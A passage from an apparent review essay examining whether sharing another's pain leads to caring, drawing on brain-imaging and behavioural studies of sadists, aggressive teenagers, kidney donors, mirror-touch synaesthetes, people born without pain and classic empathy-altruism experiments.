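The insula can respond more to an enemy's pain than to a likeable person's, so we can't conclude from its activity that people enjoy suffering only when they don't share it. In *Witnessing hateful people in pain modulates brain activity*, Fox, Sobhani and Aziz-Zadeh (2013) told Jewish men the life stories of eight people, all played by actors. Half were likeable and half were violent or hateful anti-Semites. The men then watched films of these people getting an injection in the palm. Fox and colleagues expected the areas that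 respond to pain to react more to the likeable people, but in the 16 men they analysed, the insula, cingulate cortex and striatum all responded more to the anti-Semites.

This activity could mean that the men shared the pain and enjoyed it, but Fox and colleagues think threat is a better explanation. When a film villain goes down, viewers watch closely to see whether he will get up, and close attention to someone's pain is known to increase activity in these areas. They also cite a study in which seeing a hated person's face activated much the same areas, with no pain involved.

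### Aggressive teenagers

Psychologists have often assumed that aggressive young people hurt others because they are unmoved by other people's pain. In 2009, Decety, Michalska and colleagues tested this in *Atypical empathic responses in adolescents with aggressive conduct disorder* by comparing eight teenagers who had a long history of behaviour such as fighting, bullying and cruelty with eight who had no such history. The teenagers watched animations of hands and feet in which, for example, someone dropped a heavy bowl on her own hand or one person deliberately stepped on another's toe.

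The aggressive teenagers rated the pain in the scenes about the same as the other teenagers did. But when the pain was accidental, their midcingulate cortex and left amygdala responded more strongly. Only the aggressive teenagers showed a response in the ventral striatum.

Benjamin Lahey, one of the researchers, said in an interview, "This is looking like maybe they care very much," as quoted by the blogger Neurocritic (2008) in *Hah ha*. His interpretation is almost the opposite of the tempting conclusion that the participants enjoyed what they saw.

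According to the paper, it is "difficult to decide" between enjoyment and repulsion. The evidence for enjoyment is that the amygdala responded more in teenagers whose parents had described them as sadistic, for example by saying that they found it funny when other children were upset. But the aggressive teenagers also showed a response in a part of the midbrain that triggers defensive reactions, which supports repulsion. Perhaps they found other people's pain very upsetting, had little control over their feelings and became more aggressive as a result.

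Even if Lahey is right that the pain upset them, that wouldn't amount to care. Someone who finds another's pain unbearable and lashes out has shared it, in some sense, without wanting to help the other person. So both interpretations are a problem for the view that sharing pain is enough for care, if the scans do show sharing.

The evidence for enjoyment is also weaker than the paper's emphasis on the ventral striatum suggests. When Decety and colleagues compared the two groups directly, the difference they listed in the striatum was in the right caudate, next to the accumbens. The striatum isn't among the areas they linked to the sadism ratings.

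The result could be a fluke, since each group had only eight teenagers, and later studies suggest the opposite. In *Empathic responsiveness in amygdala and anterior cingulate cortex in youths*, young people with psychopathic traits showed a weaker response than others to increasing pain in other people, in the amygdala and the ventral striatum. Dong, Ming and colleagues (2017), in *Temporoparietal Junction Hypoactivity during Pain-Related Empathy Processing in Adolescents with Conduct Disorder*, scanned 30 adolescents with conduct disorder and 36 without it. Those with the disorder had a weaker response to others' pain in a brain area that people use to think about other minds.

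Berluti, Ploe and Marsh (2023), in *Emotion processing in youths with conduct problems*, combined 23 brain-scanning studies covering 606 young people with conduct problems. Their whole-brain analysis found weaker responses to angry faces. This is only indirectly relevant to pain, but it doesn't suggest that such young people generally overreact to others' emotions. The teenagers in the 2009 study may have been more impulsive than callous, which would fit the finding that, among ordinary men, impulsive traits go with stronger responses to others' pain and callous traits with weaker ones.

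### Sexual sadism

People with sexual sadism are a clearer case, because the diagnosis involves taking pleasure in others' suffering. Harenski, Thornton and colleagues (2012), in *Increased frontotemporal activation during pain observation in sexual sadism*, scanned 15 violent sexual offenders in a secure centre in Wisconsin. Eight were sadists, according to a scale based on past behaviour. The men looked at pictures of one person hurting another and at similar scenes in which nobody was hurt, and rated how severe the pain was from 0 to 4.

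In a study by Harenski and colleagues, sadists rated other people's pain as more severe than other offenders did, and their amygdala responded more to it. Activity in the anterior insula also rose with the pain ratings in the sadists, but not in the other offenders. The researchers conclude that sadists are unusually sensitive to other people's pain. They suggest that sadists pay close attention to a victim's feelings because doing so increases their arousal, and that sadists may simulate those feelings when it suits their goals.

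If so, these men represent pain in detail, respond to it strongly and want more of it. But the blog post *I Feel Your Pain... and I Enjoy It* (2012) points out results that the paper's abstract leaves out. The ventral striatum was more active in the sadists whether or not anyone in the picture was hurt, so it can't have been responding to the pain in particular. Activity in the hypothalamus, which Harenski and colleagues had expected to show arousal, didn't differ between the groups. Nobody asked the men whether the pictures aroused them or measured their arousal. The reasons for thinking that they enjoy others' pain are their past behavior and earlier studies that measured sadists' bodily arousal directly, and the scans add very little to these.

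The scans are more useful as evidence that sadists do notice suffering, and a different kind of test also supports this. In *Empathy in sexually sadistic offenders*, Nitschke, Istrefi and colleagues (2012) gave 12 sadists and 23 other sexual offenders a computerised test with separate scores for understanding people's emotions and for feeling something in response. The sadists reported as much emotional empathy as the others, even after the researchers allowed for psychopathy. Their empathy could still be below normal, because the comparison group had also committed sexual offences and may have had low empathy too.

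Harenski's group has since scanned many more men, this time to measure brain structure. Petrova (2026), in *Incarcerated men with sexual sadism show distinct anatomical brain traits*, reports that 19 sadists among 232 prisoners had more grey matter in areas for understanding other minds and for recognising faces and bodies. The amygdala and the main reward areas did not differ. The size of a brain area is weak evidence of how someone uses it, but the result fits Harenski's suggestion that sadists are attentive to their victims.

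### Activity in a reward area and pleasure

The 2013 study of 121 prisoners also gives some support to the idea that callous people enjoy others' pain. Decety and colleagues found that, among the men with the highest psychopathy scores, those with more callous and manipulative traits had a stronger response in the ventral striatum when they imagined someone else in pain. Aftermath's *Different patterns of connectivity between brain regions involved in empathic arousal* (2025), a summary for the general public, includes the researchers' suggestion that some highly psychopathic people may find others' pain rewarding.

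The striatum responds to more than rewards. According to the 2009 paper on teenagers, unpleasant, new or intense events can also activate it, and avoiding something bad depends on it too. Suppose, for illustration, that the ventral striatum responds to 80 percent of pleasant events and 40 percent of unpleasant but gripping ones. If we first thought a prisoner was equally likely to be pleased or unpleasantly gripped, seeing a response should raise our estimate of the chance that he was pleased to only two in three.

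The striatum may also be unusual in psychopathy for reasons unrelated to other people. Johanson and colleagues describe several studies that found it enlarged, though another found that the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, was 13 percent smaller.

Brain activity is much stronger evidence of enjoyment when it is linked to something people say or do. The accumbens responded more strongly to the unfair player's pain in men who wanted revenge, and there is no obvious reason for that difference if it responded only because the pain was gripping. The fans' refusal to help their rivals is similar evidence. The studies of teenagers, sadists and prisoners provide weaker evidence, because none of them recorded how much participants enjoyed the pain they saw.

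In the self-report study *Disentangling Counter-Empathy*, people who scored higher on a measure of "affective sadism" reported more positive feelings when they read about someone suffering emotional harm, and more willingness to inflict similar harm. Both links remained when the researchers controlled for empathy, so enjoying others' pain doesn't seem to be just a lack of empathy. The links were weak, and people may hide or exaggerate such feelings. Still, many people readily admit to enjoying a rival's suffering, so there is little reason to doubt that some people enjoy the suffering of others.

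### Whether cruel people share the pain

Someone who thinks sharing another's pain is enough to produce care can accept that some people enjoy others' suffering but deny that they share it, and the evidence so far is consistent with this reply. Fox, Harenski and the researchers who studied teenagers in 2009 didn't inflict pain on participants in the scanner, so they couldn't check whether the same brain areas responded to participants' own pain and to other people's. Singer's team did, and found that the men's insula stopped responding to the unfair player's pain. In the 2013 study, too, men with more callous traits had a weaker response in the insula. None of these studies tested for a shared code.

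Researchers could run that test by training a program on brain scans of sadists in pain, then checking whether it detects pain in their scans while they watch someone whose suffering they say they enjoy. If it did, the defender would have to explain how someone can share another's pain, by a measure independent of helping, and still want the other person to suffer more.

One possible answer is that sharing always gives a push towards care, but that a stronger pleasure can outweigh it. The other possibility is that cruelty reverses the value of the shared pain itself. For a cruel onlooker, the two would look like this:

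value of the other's pain = pleasure − shared pain

value of the other's pain = 0.5 × shared pain

With a pleasure of 3 and a shared pain of 2, both formulas give a value of 1, so the onlooker enjoys the scene equally under either. If the shared pain rises to 4, the first formula gives −1 and the second gives 2. Making a cruel person more sensitive to the victim's pain would therefore reduce the cruelty under the first formula and increase it under the second.

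The first formula would support only the weaker claim that sharing always contributes something to care. The second would be the clearest example of the same shared state serving opposite motives. Harenski's sadists fit the second slightly better, because their insula response was higher when they thought the pain was worse, and they want pain to be bad. Singer's men fit the first, since their pleasure appeared when no sign of shared pain remained to restrain it. The two groups may be cruel in different ways, since a man who wants revenge is less interested in his victim's feelings than one who finds them exciting.

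## Kidney donors, mirror-touch synaesthetes and people born without pain

Besides asking whether cruel people share their victims' pain, researchers can measure how much unusually caring people share the pain of others. They can also find people who share others' pain unusually strongly, or who have never felt pain themselves, and study how they respond to others.

### Giving a kidney to a stranger

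Donating a kidney to a stranger is one of the clearest cases of care. The donor has surgery and loses an organ for someone they may never meet. Some donors may want admiration, but they could get it in easier ways. *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* (O'Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues, 2019) reports that fewer than 350 Americans do this each year.

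A year earlier, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues (2018) had published *Extraordinary Altruists Exhibit Enhanced Self–Other Overlap in Neural Responses to Distress*, a study of 25 donors and 27 similar people who hadn't donated. During part of the scan, a device pressed painfully on the participant's right thumbnail. In other parts, participants watched a live video of a stranger's hand in the same device (the stranger was an actor). A tone sounded several seconds before possible pain, so the researchers could study fear as well as pain.

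In the anterior insula, donors' responses to their own pain and to the stranger's overlapped more than controls' did, both during the pain and during the fearful wait. Jarrett (2018), in *Super altruists (who've donated a kidney to a stranger)*, reports that donors whose left insula responded strongly to their own pain also tended to respond strongly to the stranger's, while controls showed no such link. Yet donors and controls rated themselves equally empathic, which is another reason to distrust empathy questionnaires.

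To look for a shared code, O'Connell and colleagues reanalysed the same scans to check whether a program trained on participants' own pain could detect the stranger's, and vice versa. They did the same for the wait before the pain. They also analysed a second viewing, after participants had been asked to imagine how the stranger felt.

| | First viewing | After the instruction to empathise |
|---|---|---|
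| Waiting for pain | More similar patterns in donors, in the left insula | More similar patterns in donors, in the cingulate and visual cortex |
| Pain | More similar patterns in donors, in the right insula, the cingulate and an area that helps prepare movements | No reliable difference |

The program's success suggests that donors do represent a stranger's distress more as they represent their own. But this analysis doesn't replicate the earlier one, because both used the same sample of 52 people, and a fluke in that sample could affect both.

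The results for pain resemble Meffert's results for offenders with psychopathy. An instruction brought the offenders close to ordinary people, and here it seems to have brought ordinary people close to donors. O'Connell and colleagues conclude that donors are readier than others to share pain but no better at it, whereas with fear they are both readier and better. The conclusion about fear is shaky, because after the instruction the difference in the left insula no longer appeared and one in the cingulate did, and a lasting ability should show up in the same place both times. The instructed viewing also always came second, as it did in Meffert's study.

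Donors and controls apparently thought the stranger was in about the same amount of pain, rating it 4.1 and 3.9 on a seven-point scale. This is the most interesting result for the dispute over care and understanding, because the groups did about equally well on a simple measure of understanding but differed in how much they shared the stranger's pain.

### Which comes first

It's tempting to conclude that donors gave a kidney because they share strangers' distress. The scans fit several other explanations equally well.

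Care could come before the similarity in brain responses. Someone who cares about a stranger will watch her hand more closely and think more about what she is going through, and both could make the brain's responses to her pain and to one's own more similar. The instruction to empathise would then close the gap in responses to pain by getting the controls to do what the donors did unprompted.

Donating could also change people. The researchers scanned the donors after their operations, and someone who has had surgery for a stranger may think differently about strangers in pain. The operation might even explain why the researchers had to set the pressure device about 50 percent higher for donors than for controls to make it feel equally painful. The differences between the groups remained when O'Connell and colleagues took this higher pressure into account.

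Something else, such as feeling close to people in general, could also cause both the overlap and the donation. Donors reported including the stranger in their sense of self more than controls did, and Jarrett notes that this closeness statistically accounted for some of the overlap. Researchers could investigate this by scanning people who have only enquired about donating, then seeing who goes through with it.

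Even if overlap leads people to donate, it can't be enough by itself. About one American in a million gives a kidney to a stranger in any year. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all donors have high overlap and only a tenth of everyone else does. A person with high overlap would then be five times as likely to donate as the average person, but the chance in any year would still be only about five in a million. High overlap might be enough for smaller kindnesses, but nobody in these experiments had the chance to help the stranger. The donor findings therefore don't establish that overlap causes giving, which matters outside neuroscience because AI researchers have used them to justify training language models to represent self and other alike (see a later section).

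### The caring continuum

Abigail Marsh, the senior researcher in this group, places extraordinary altruists at one end of a continuum of caring, people with psychopathy at the other, and most people in between. Much of the evidence concerns how people respond to others' fear. O'Connell and colleagues cite earlier work, some of it Marsh's, in which highly altruistic people responded more than others to frightened faces. People with psychopathy tend to respond less.

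Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022), in *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, looked for the same opposition in moral thinking by comparing 61 kidney donors with 58 controls. Donors expressed more concern than controls about harm, but not about any other area of morality the study measured. They also endorsed impartial beneficence, the idea that we should help people however distant they are from us, but not the idea that it's fine to harm some people for the greater good. The researchers describe this pattern as broadly the opposite of the one seen in psychopathy. They had also expected donors and controls to differ in their basic values, but found no difference.

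Sonne and Gash (2018), in *Psychopathy to Altruism*, draw a similar spectrum as a hump-shaped curve, with callous psychopaths and "zealous altruists" in the two thin tails. They propose that culture and training can shift the whole curve. Racial hatred, for example, would shift it towards selfishness, and training in compassion would shift it away. The curve is a hypothesis, and they did not plot it from measurements.

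People range from very callous to very caring, but a single mechanism need not explain the whole range. Incomes also form a continuum, and illness makes many people poor, but hardly anyone gets rich by being unusually healthy. For representing others like oneself to be the mechanism, it would have to be weak in people with psychopathy, strong in kidney donors and intermediate in everyone else. Brain scans of offenders conflict on whether it is weak in psychopathy.

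Later work on altruists points more towards how they value other people. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* covers 347 altruists, including 27 who had received a Carnegie Medal for risking their lives to save someone. The researchers tested them for traits such as fearlessness, impulsiveness and empathy. The altruists stood out from controls for their unselfish traits and for choices that gave unusual weight to other people's outcomes.

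One such choice involves social discounting, the tendency to give up less for people the further they are from us. A common formula is:

value of a benefit to someone else = value of the same benefit to oneself ÷ (1 + k × social distance)

Social distance runs from 1 for the person closest to you to about 100 for a stranger, and k measures how fast generosity falls as distance increases. At a k of 0.05, a stranger's benefit counts for about a sixth as much as one's own, and at a k of 0.01 it counts for half as much. Altruists' generosity falls more slowly with distance than other people's. They also report less personal distress in emergencies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they help because other people's pain hurts them so much.

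This doesn't make sharing irrelevant. O'Connell and colleagues suggest that the overlap in the insula reflects how similarly donors value a stranger's distress and their own. Since much of the shared code seems to concern unpleasantness in general, someone who minds a stranger's pain more might well show more overlap. In that case, the overlap would result from valuing the stranger, and the donor scans would offer little evidence about where that value comes from. The work on social discounting describes altruists well but doesn't explain them either, because giving weight to other people's outcomes is close to what caring means.

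### Feeling another person's touch

People with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch on their own body when they see someone touch another person. In synaesthesia generally, input to one sense sets off an experience in another, such as seeing colours when reading letters. A survey of students found that 1.6 percent had the mirror-touch kind. People with mirror-pain synaesthesia feel pain when they see someone else in pain, as some volunteers did in Li's study of the boundary between self and other.

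If sharing produced care, mirror-touch synaesthetes should care more than most of us. An early study seemed to support this, but it tested only ten, and they scored higher than controls on just one part of one empathy questionnaire. In *Mirror-Touch Synaesthesia Is Not Associated with Heightened Empathy*, Baron-Cohen, Robson and colleagues (2016) repeated the test on 46 mirror-touch synaesthetes, 36 people who see letters in colour and 46 people without synaesthesia.

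The mirror-touch group had no advantage on any measure. On the part of the questionnaire where the earlier study had found an advantage, they averaged 12.6 and the people without synaesthesia averaged 14.0, a difference that could be due to chance. They were also no better at reading eyes or recognising expressions, and they scored lower on social skills. Of the 135 mirror-touch synaesthetes who were eligible before the researchers narrowed the group, 41 also reported an autism diagnosis, though this rate is probably inflated because some recruits came from an autism research database.

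The synaesthetes also watched clips in which someone touched a fan, a lamp or a loudspeaker. They again reported feeling touch on their own bodies, with an average strength of 1.1 out of 5, compared with 1.5 when a person was touched. A person can evidently feel an observed touch on their own body without representing anyone's feelings, and presumably without feeling sympathy.

But these results are a poor test of whether sharing produces care. On Millidge's account, a light touch on the cheek has hardly any value to spread to other people, so pain would be a fairer test. Baron-Cohen and colleagues also measured empathy mostly by questionnaire and gave participants no chance to help anyone.

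In *Enhanced self-reported affect and prosocial behaviour without differential physiological responses*, Ioumpa, Graham and colleagues (2019) measured generosity by asking 18 women who mirror others' touch or pain, and a similar number who don't, to divide money between themselves and another player. The synaesthetes gave away more. They also said that pictures of touch and pain affected them more strongly, but their physical responses didn't differ from the other women's. *Differential prosocial behavior without altered physical responses in mirror sensory synesthesia* (2016) is a thesis that seems to describe the same experiment. Its measures included heart rate, sweating, pupil size and the stress hormone cortisol, and it reports that the synaesthetes scored higher on only some of the empathy tests.

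The other player wasn't in pain, so the women had no pain to share when they gave. Years of feeling other people's sensations may have made them more generous generally, or their generosity may have nothing to do with mirroring. According to the thesis, they had the open and outgoing personalities typical of other kinds of synaesthete, so a comparison group who see letters in colour, like Baron-Cohen's, would have been useful.

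### Paying to reduce someone's pain

In a later experiment, reported in *Neural mechanisms of costly helping in the general population and mirror-pain synesthetes* (2024), Ioumpa, Gallo and colleagues showed participants a video of a woman receiving a painful shock or a slap on the hand with a belt. Participants then had six credits, worth ten cents each, which they could keep or spend to weaken the next shock or slap. Each credit spent reduced its intensity by one point on a ten-point scale. They then watched the woman's reaction to the second shock or slap.

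The 13 people who said they had mirror-pain synaesthesia spent an average of 3.3 credits per trial, while the 18 controls spent 1.9. Over 60 trials, that comes to about €20 for the synaesthetes and €12 for the controls. The synaesthetes also adjusted their spending more closely to how much pain the woman seemed to be in. Scores on the empathy questionnaire didn't predict spending, much as in Massaccesi's squeezing experiment.

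This is a large difference, and it's the best evidence in this area that people who share others' pain more also help more. But the researchers sorted people into groups by asking them, at the end of the experiment, whether they feel others' pain in everyday life, and someone who has just repeatedly paid to spare a woman pain may be more inclined to say yes. When the researchers used a more detailed questionnaire instead, the difference was smaller and much less certain. The sample also overlaps with that of the 2019 study, in which seven of the participants had taken part as synaesthetes.

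The results also don't fit the researchers' prediction very well. They expected the synaesthetes to differ most from the controls when the video showed only the hand, because it's easier to feel a slap on one's own hand than a facial expression. But the groups differed just as much when the pain showed in the woman's face. Her hand was visible in those videos too, which may have made the difference between the two kinds of video less clear. Brain activity was closer to what they expected. For the hand videos, the synaesthetes' spending correlated more closely than the controls' with activity in a brain area that processes bodily sensation.

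An even bigger problem is that paying helped the synaesthetes themselves. For someone who feels the woman's pain, each credit buys two things:

gain from one credit = concern for the woman + relief for oneself − the credit

A synaesthete with no concern for the woman might still pay, to avoid feeling pain while watching the second video. Ioumpa and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two motives. Letting people switch off the second video for free would separate them. A synaesthete who wanted only relief would switch it off and keep the money, while one who cared about the woman would go on paying.

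### Too little distance

*Atypical emotion sharing in individuals with mirror sensory synaesthesia* (2024) reports almost the opposite result. Twenty synaesthetes and 34 controls watched people describe upsetting events from their lives, rated the speaker's feelings and their own, and recorded a short message to the speaker. The synaesthetes' ratings of their own feelings were closer to their ratings of the speaker's, but their messages contained fewer phrases such as "I'm sorry to hear" or "that sounds awful" than the controls' did.

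The researchers see this as a sign that sharing can go too far, because someone who can't tell whose distress they are feeling may have trouble responding to it. They mention interviews in which synaesthetes described being overwhelmed. One spoke of being "unable to keep the volume down" around people with strong emotions, and some withdraw to protect themselves.

The idea is plausible, but the measure of sharing is odd. It subtracts people's ratings of their own feelings from their ratings of the speaker's, and counts a smaller gap as more sharing. The paper gives an example of how this can mislead. If a man's distress is 8 out of 10, an observer who recognises this and feels a 5 has a gap of 3. An observer who also feels a 5 but mistakes the man's distress for a 6 has a gap of 1, and so counts as sharing more. When the researchers compared people's own feelings with what the speakers said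 they had felt, the groups didn't differ.

Saying sorry also takes little effort, and some caring people aren't good at it. The synaesthetes had more autistic traits and more alexithymia than the controls. The researchers controlled for these differences in their analysis of the ratings, but not in the tests they report for the messages.

There is independent evidence that some mirror-touch synaesthetes have trouble keeping self and other apart. In *Mirror-touch synaesthesia*, Santiesteban, Bird and colleagues found that they were worse than people without the condition at stopping themselves from imitating someone, but no worse at taking another person's visual perspective or working out what others think. The review *Visual perspective and body ownership modulate vicarious pain and touch* contrasts two explanations of the synaesthesia, trouble separating self from other and overactivity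 in the brain areas that process bodily sensation, and notes that both could be right.

If mirror-touch synaesthetes sometimes treat another person's pain as their own, their experience is closer to emotional contagion than to affect sharing. Someone who thinks that sharing produces care could then say that synaesthetes don't share in the right way. But that reply adds a condition, because sharing would then produce care only in people who can also keep track of who is suffering.

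### People who have never felt pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain grow up without feeling ordinary physical pain, typically because their pain fibres are abnormal. If care for someone in pain depends on the value a person has learned to place on their own pain, these people should have very little basis for such care.

*Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), by Nicolas Danziger and colleagues, tested how people born without pain judge other people's pain. When they read about painful situations, they rated how much each would hurt about the same as controls did. They were also about as likely as controls to see pain in a facial expression. But when they watched video clips of injuries without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction, they gave lower and more variable pain ratings than controls and found the clips less upsetting.

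Among these patients, but not the controls, those with more emotional empathy recognised more pain in others. The researchers suggest that people who can't draw on their own experience of pain need a good deal of empathy to appreciate other people's pain, and may otherwise badly underestimate it.

Danziger, Faillenot and Peyron then scanned 13 patients and 13 controls as they watched similar clips and expressions of pain. The researchers expected the patients' anterior insula and midcingulate cortex to respond less, according to a passage quoted in *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009). But Jarrett (2009) reports in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* that both areas responded in the patients as well.

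These areas can't have been replaying a remembered physical pain in the patients. Much empathy research treats a response there as a sign that someone shares another's pain, and the patients' responses are probably the best demonstration that it needn't be. This problem affects the donor studies less, because they compared each person's responses to felt and observed pain.

The patients may still have shared some of what the other person felt, since they have known grief, fear and rejection. Danziger's team suggests that the insula and cingulate were responding to how upsetting the scenes were. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* lists other possibilities. The two areas may respond to anything important, or the patients may have reached the same response by thinking about the other person's point of view. Their brains may also have developed differently because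 they grew up without pain.

Some evidence suggests that the patients rely more on perspective taking. Patients with higher empathy scores had stronger responses in areas along the middle of the brain that help with taking another's perspective, but controls with higher scores did not. *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in doctors, reports the same link for pained faces in part of the cingulate. The controls had a stronger bodily reaction when their insula and midcingulate cortex were more active, and the patients didn't. The patients seem to have responded to others' pain in a similar way, but with less of a bodily reaction.

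Both Millidge and Heyes could explain why patients in the 2006 study did well with faces and badly with injuries alone. A patient has never learned that a crushed finger is bad, so that badness can't carry over to the sight of someone else's crushed finger. But the patient has seen miserable faces while feeling miserable, so the link between a distressed face and distress could form in the usual way.

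Neither study shows that the patients care about others' pain, because nobody asked them to give anything up. Massaccesi's squeezing task would be an unusually good test. The patients would have little reason to squeeze to spare themselves shocks that don't hurt. If they squeezed hard to spare a stranger, they would be treating the pain as bad for someone else even though it had never been bad for them, so their concern could hardly have come from their own experience of that pain. It might have come from their experience of other kinds of suffering, or from learning that people hate being in pain.

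### Which hypothesis each group favours

The evidence from kidney donors slightly favours the two views on which sharing contributes to care. If sharing served only to predict people, it would be odd for the most caring people to share the stranger's pain more than other people do but judge it no differently. This would not be odd, however, if they share more because they care and pay closer attention. The evidence doesn't help decide whether sharing is enough to produce care or is only part of what produces it.

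Mirror-touch synaesthetes fit the ingredient view best. Some of them pay more to reduce another person's pain, but how they respond to the extra feeling seems to depend on whether they can tell it apart from their own and whether they can escape it. Their paying more would be much weaker evidence if they did it to relieve their own discomfort.

People born without pain can understand another's pain, and probably be upset by it, without having felt pain themselves. This is what we would expect if care has a separate source. But their weaker response to an injury when nobody visibly suffers is easier to explain if one's own pain normally supports concern for others, as the ingredient view holds. These cases don't refute the view that sharing is sufficient for care, because that view allows care to arise in other ways.

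## Experiments that change sharing or valuation and measure helping

To find out whether sharing leads to giving or caring leads to sharing, researchers can randomly choose whose sharing to weaken and then measure who helps. The groups should otherwise be alike, so a reliable difference in helping must come from the intervention. Scans of kidney donors can't show which leads to which, however many donors researchers scan.

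Researchers who try to change sharing or valuation often change other things too. A pill that dulls empathy might also make people less willing to exert themselves, and a drug that silences part of a rat's brain might stop the rat from remembering what each lever does.

### Oneness or concern

Psychologists were debating a version of this question in the 1990s. Batson had tried for years to show that people who feel concern for someone help for that person's sake. *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* (Miyazono and Inarimori, 2021) describes one of his experiments. Women watched a monitor that they believed showed a young woman called Elaine receiving electric shocks. Elaine seemed unusually sensitive to the shocks, and the researchers asked each participant to take her place. Some participants could leave if they refused, while others would have to keep watching.

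Women who had learned that Elaine's values and interests were very different from their own helped less when they could leave, but those who had learned that she was very similar to them helped just as readily whether or not they could leave. If this second group had only wanted to stop feeling bad, they should also have helped less when they could leave. They may have expected to keep thinking about Elaine at home, but Miyazono and Inarimori cite later work in which empathy led people to help even when they could escape psychologically. The synaesthetes who paid to weaken a woman's pain in the other experiment were not given the choice to leave.

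But the researchers had raised concern for Elaine by making her seem similar to the participant. Cialdini, Brown and colleagues argue in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997) that whatever raises concern for someone also raises "oneness", the sense that part of oneself is in the other person, so helping the other would partly be helping oneself. They call this motive nonaltruistic rather than selfish, because they think the distinction between selfish and selfless no longer applies when self and other merge. Oneness, as they describe it, is a much looser kind of overlap than the one researchers look for in the insula, because it doesn't involve confusing one's own body with the other person's. If your friend stubs a toe, your own toe doesn't hurt, though you might wince.

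In their first study, 90 students each thought of a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, and imagined that this person had just lost their apartment. They chose how much help to offer, from none to letting the person move in rent-free. One option in between was to spend a few hours driving around to look at places. They then rated their concern with words such as "compassionate" and "tender". Two questions measured oneness. Students picked one of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles to represent the relationship, and said how far they would use the word "we" for it.

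| Average score | Near stranger | Acquaintance | Good friend | Close relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help offered (maximum 8.3) | 1.2 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| Concern (1 to 7) | 3.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Oneness (1 to 7) | 1.5 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 4.6 |

As relationships got closer, concern stopped rising at acquaintances, while oneness and help kept rising up to good friends. Students who felt more concern offered more help, but this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for oneness. Oneness still predicted help whatever the level of concern. Two more studies, which added scenarios about orphaned children and a person who needed to make a phone call, gave the same result.

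The researchers randomly assigned the closeness of the relationship, not concern or oneness, so the most important step in the argument is still a correlation. Helping correlated at 0.76 with oneness and 0.45 with concern. Suppose, for illustration, that concern and oneness correlated at 0.59. Since 0.59 × 0.76 is about 0.45, concern would add nothing to a prediction based on oneness. We would see these numbers if oneness caused both concern and helping, but also if concern caused oneness and oneness caused helping. In the second case, the help would begin with concern.

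Oneness ratings may also just reflect how close two people are. Most people think they ought to take in a homeless sister and would circle "we" for her, but the choice of "we" doesn't explain the sense of duty. Cialdini and colleagues reply that the pattern was the same among students who thought of near strangers. But in that group, concern no longer reliably predicted helping once the researchers accounted for distress, sadness and selfish motives, even before they added oneness.

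Batson and five colleagues responded the same year with experiments that changed perspective taking directly. They told some participants to imagine how a person in need felt and others to stay objective, and said that the person attended either the participants' own university or a rival one. Imagining the person's feelings increased helping in both cases, and three measures of merging didn't explain the increase. Neuberg, Cialdini and colleagues (1997), in *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping*, objected that Batson's group hadn't measured the alternative explanations properly. They concluded that merging produces costly help and that concern alone produces superficial help at best. Maner, Luce and colleagues, in *The effects of perspective taking on motivations for helping*, also used the perspective-taking instruction. They too found that people who felt more concern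 helped more, but the link disappeared when they controlled for oneness and negative feelings.

The two sides couldn't settle the matter this way, because imagining someone's feelings can increase both concern and oneness. A decisive experiment would have to raise one without the other. Cialdini's third study comes close to this with one result, in which more serious needs raised concern but not oneness, and students offered more help. However, the kinds of help students could choose differed between the three situations, so the amounts are hard to compare. In the researchers' statistical model, concern also didn't account for the increase in help.

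### What merging would have to mean

In *Egoism, Empathy, and Self-Other Merging* (2011), the philosopher Joshua May argues that the merging explanation fails whatever the data show. A woman who takes Elaine's shocks would have a selfish motive if she believed that she herself existed in two bodies, but hardly anyone believes that. If she sees Elaine as a separate person and wants her to stop suffering, her motive looks altruistic. Swapping places with Elaine is also hard to explain unless the helper sees her as someone else, since a person who made no distinction between herself and Elaine would gain nothing from the swap.

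Miyazono and Inarimori suggest a more plausible kind of merging. A participant might come to think of herself and Elaine as "we", and count Elaine's welfare as part of "our" welfare, as fans or classmates do. Her help would be altruistic at the level of the individuals and egoistic at the level of the group. This account avoids May's objection, but it no longer requires her to represent Elaine's pain in the same way as her own, just as a soldier can risk his life for his unit without feeling what the others feel.

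In the National Humanities Center essay, Batson himself suggests that empathy for strangers is a generalisation of the parental instinct. This explanation doesn't require merging self and other either, because parents can want a baby to stop crying without mistaking it for themselves.

A more direct way to make people represent another person like themselves is to ask them to imagine being in that person's place. In Batson, Lishner and colleagues' *As you would have them do unto you*, participants assigned themselves and someone else to two tasks, one clearly more pleasant. Imagining themselves in the other person's place did little to make them fairer, but imagining the other person's feelings made them more likely to give the other person the pleasant task. In a second experiment, where participants started with a much better deal than the other person, imagining themselves in the other's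 place did lead them to share.

The first experiment is a problem for the view that representing another like oneself is enough to produce care, because the instruction closest to that description had the weaker effect. Imagining yourself in someone's place may only remind you how much you would like the pleasant task. It may help when it draws attention to an unfair advantage, as in the second experiment. But nobody measured whether either instruction made participants represent themselves and the other person more similarly.

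### Blaming the feeling on a capsule

Miyazono and Inarimori describe another of Batson's experiments, which changed how people interpreted their feelings. Participants swallowed an inert capsule after being told that it would either relax them or make them feel aroused. They then heard a news report about Katie Banks, a fictional student struggling after the death of her parents. Some participants imagined how Katie felt, while others paid attention to the broadcasting techniques.

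Participants who imagined Katie's feelings and expected the capsule to relax them offered to help most often. Those who imagined her feelings but expected the capsule to arouse them helped less. They were probably moved too, but attributed the feeling to the capsule.

If both groups had the same feeling, it wasn't enough by itself, and its effect on helping depended on what they thought it was about. That fits the view that sharing is one ingredient of care. Someone who thinks sharing is sufficient could answer that affect sharing, by definition, requires knowing that the feeling comes from the other person. People who blamed the capsule would then have had the feeling without sharing it. This is a fair reply, but it implies that care depends partly on understanding the feeling.

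### Placebo painkillers

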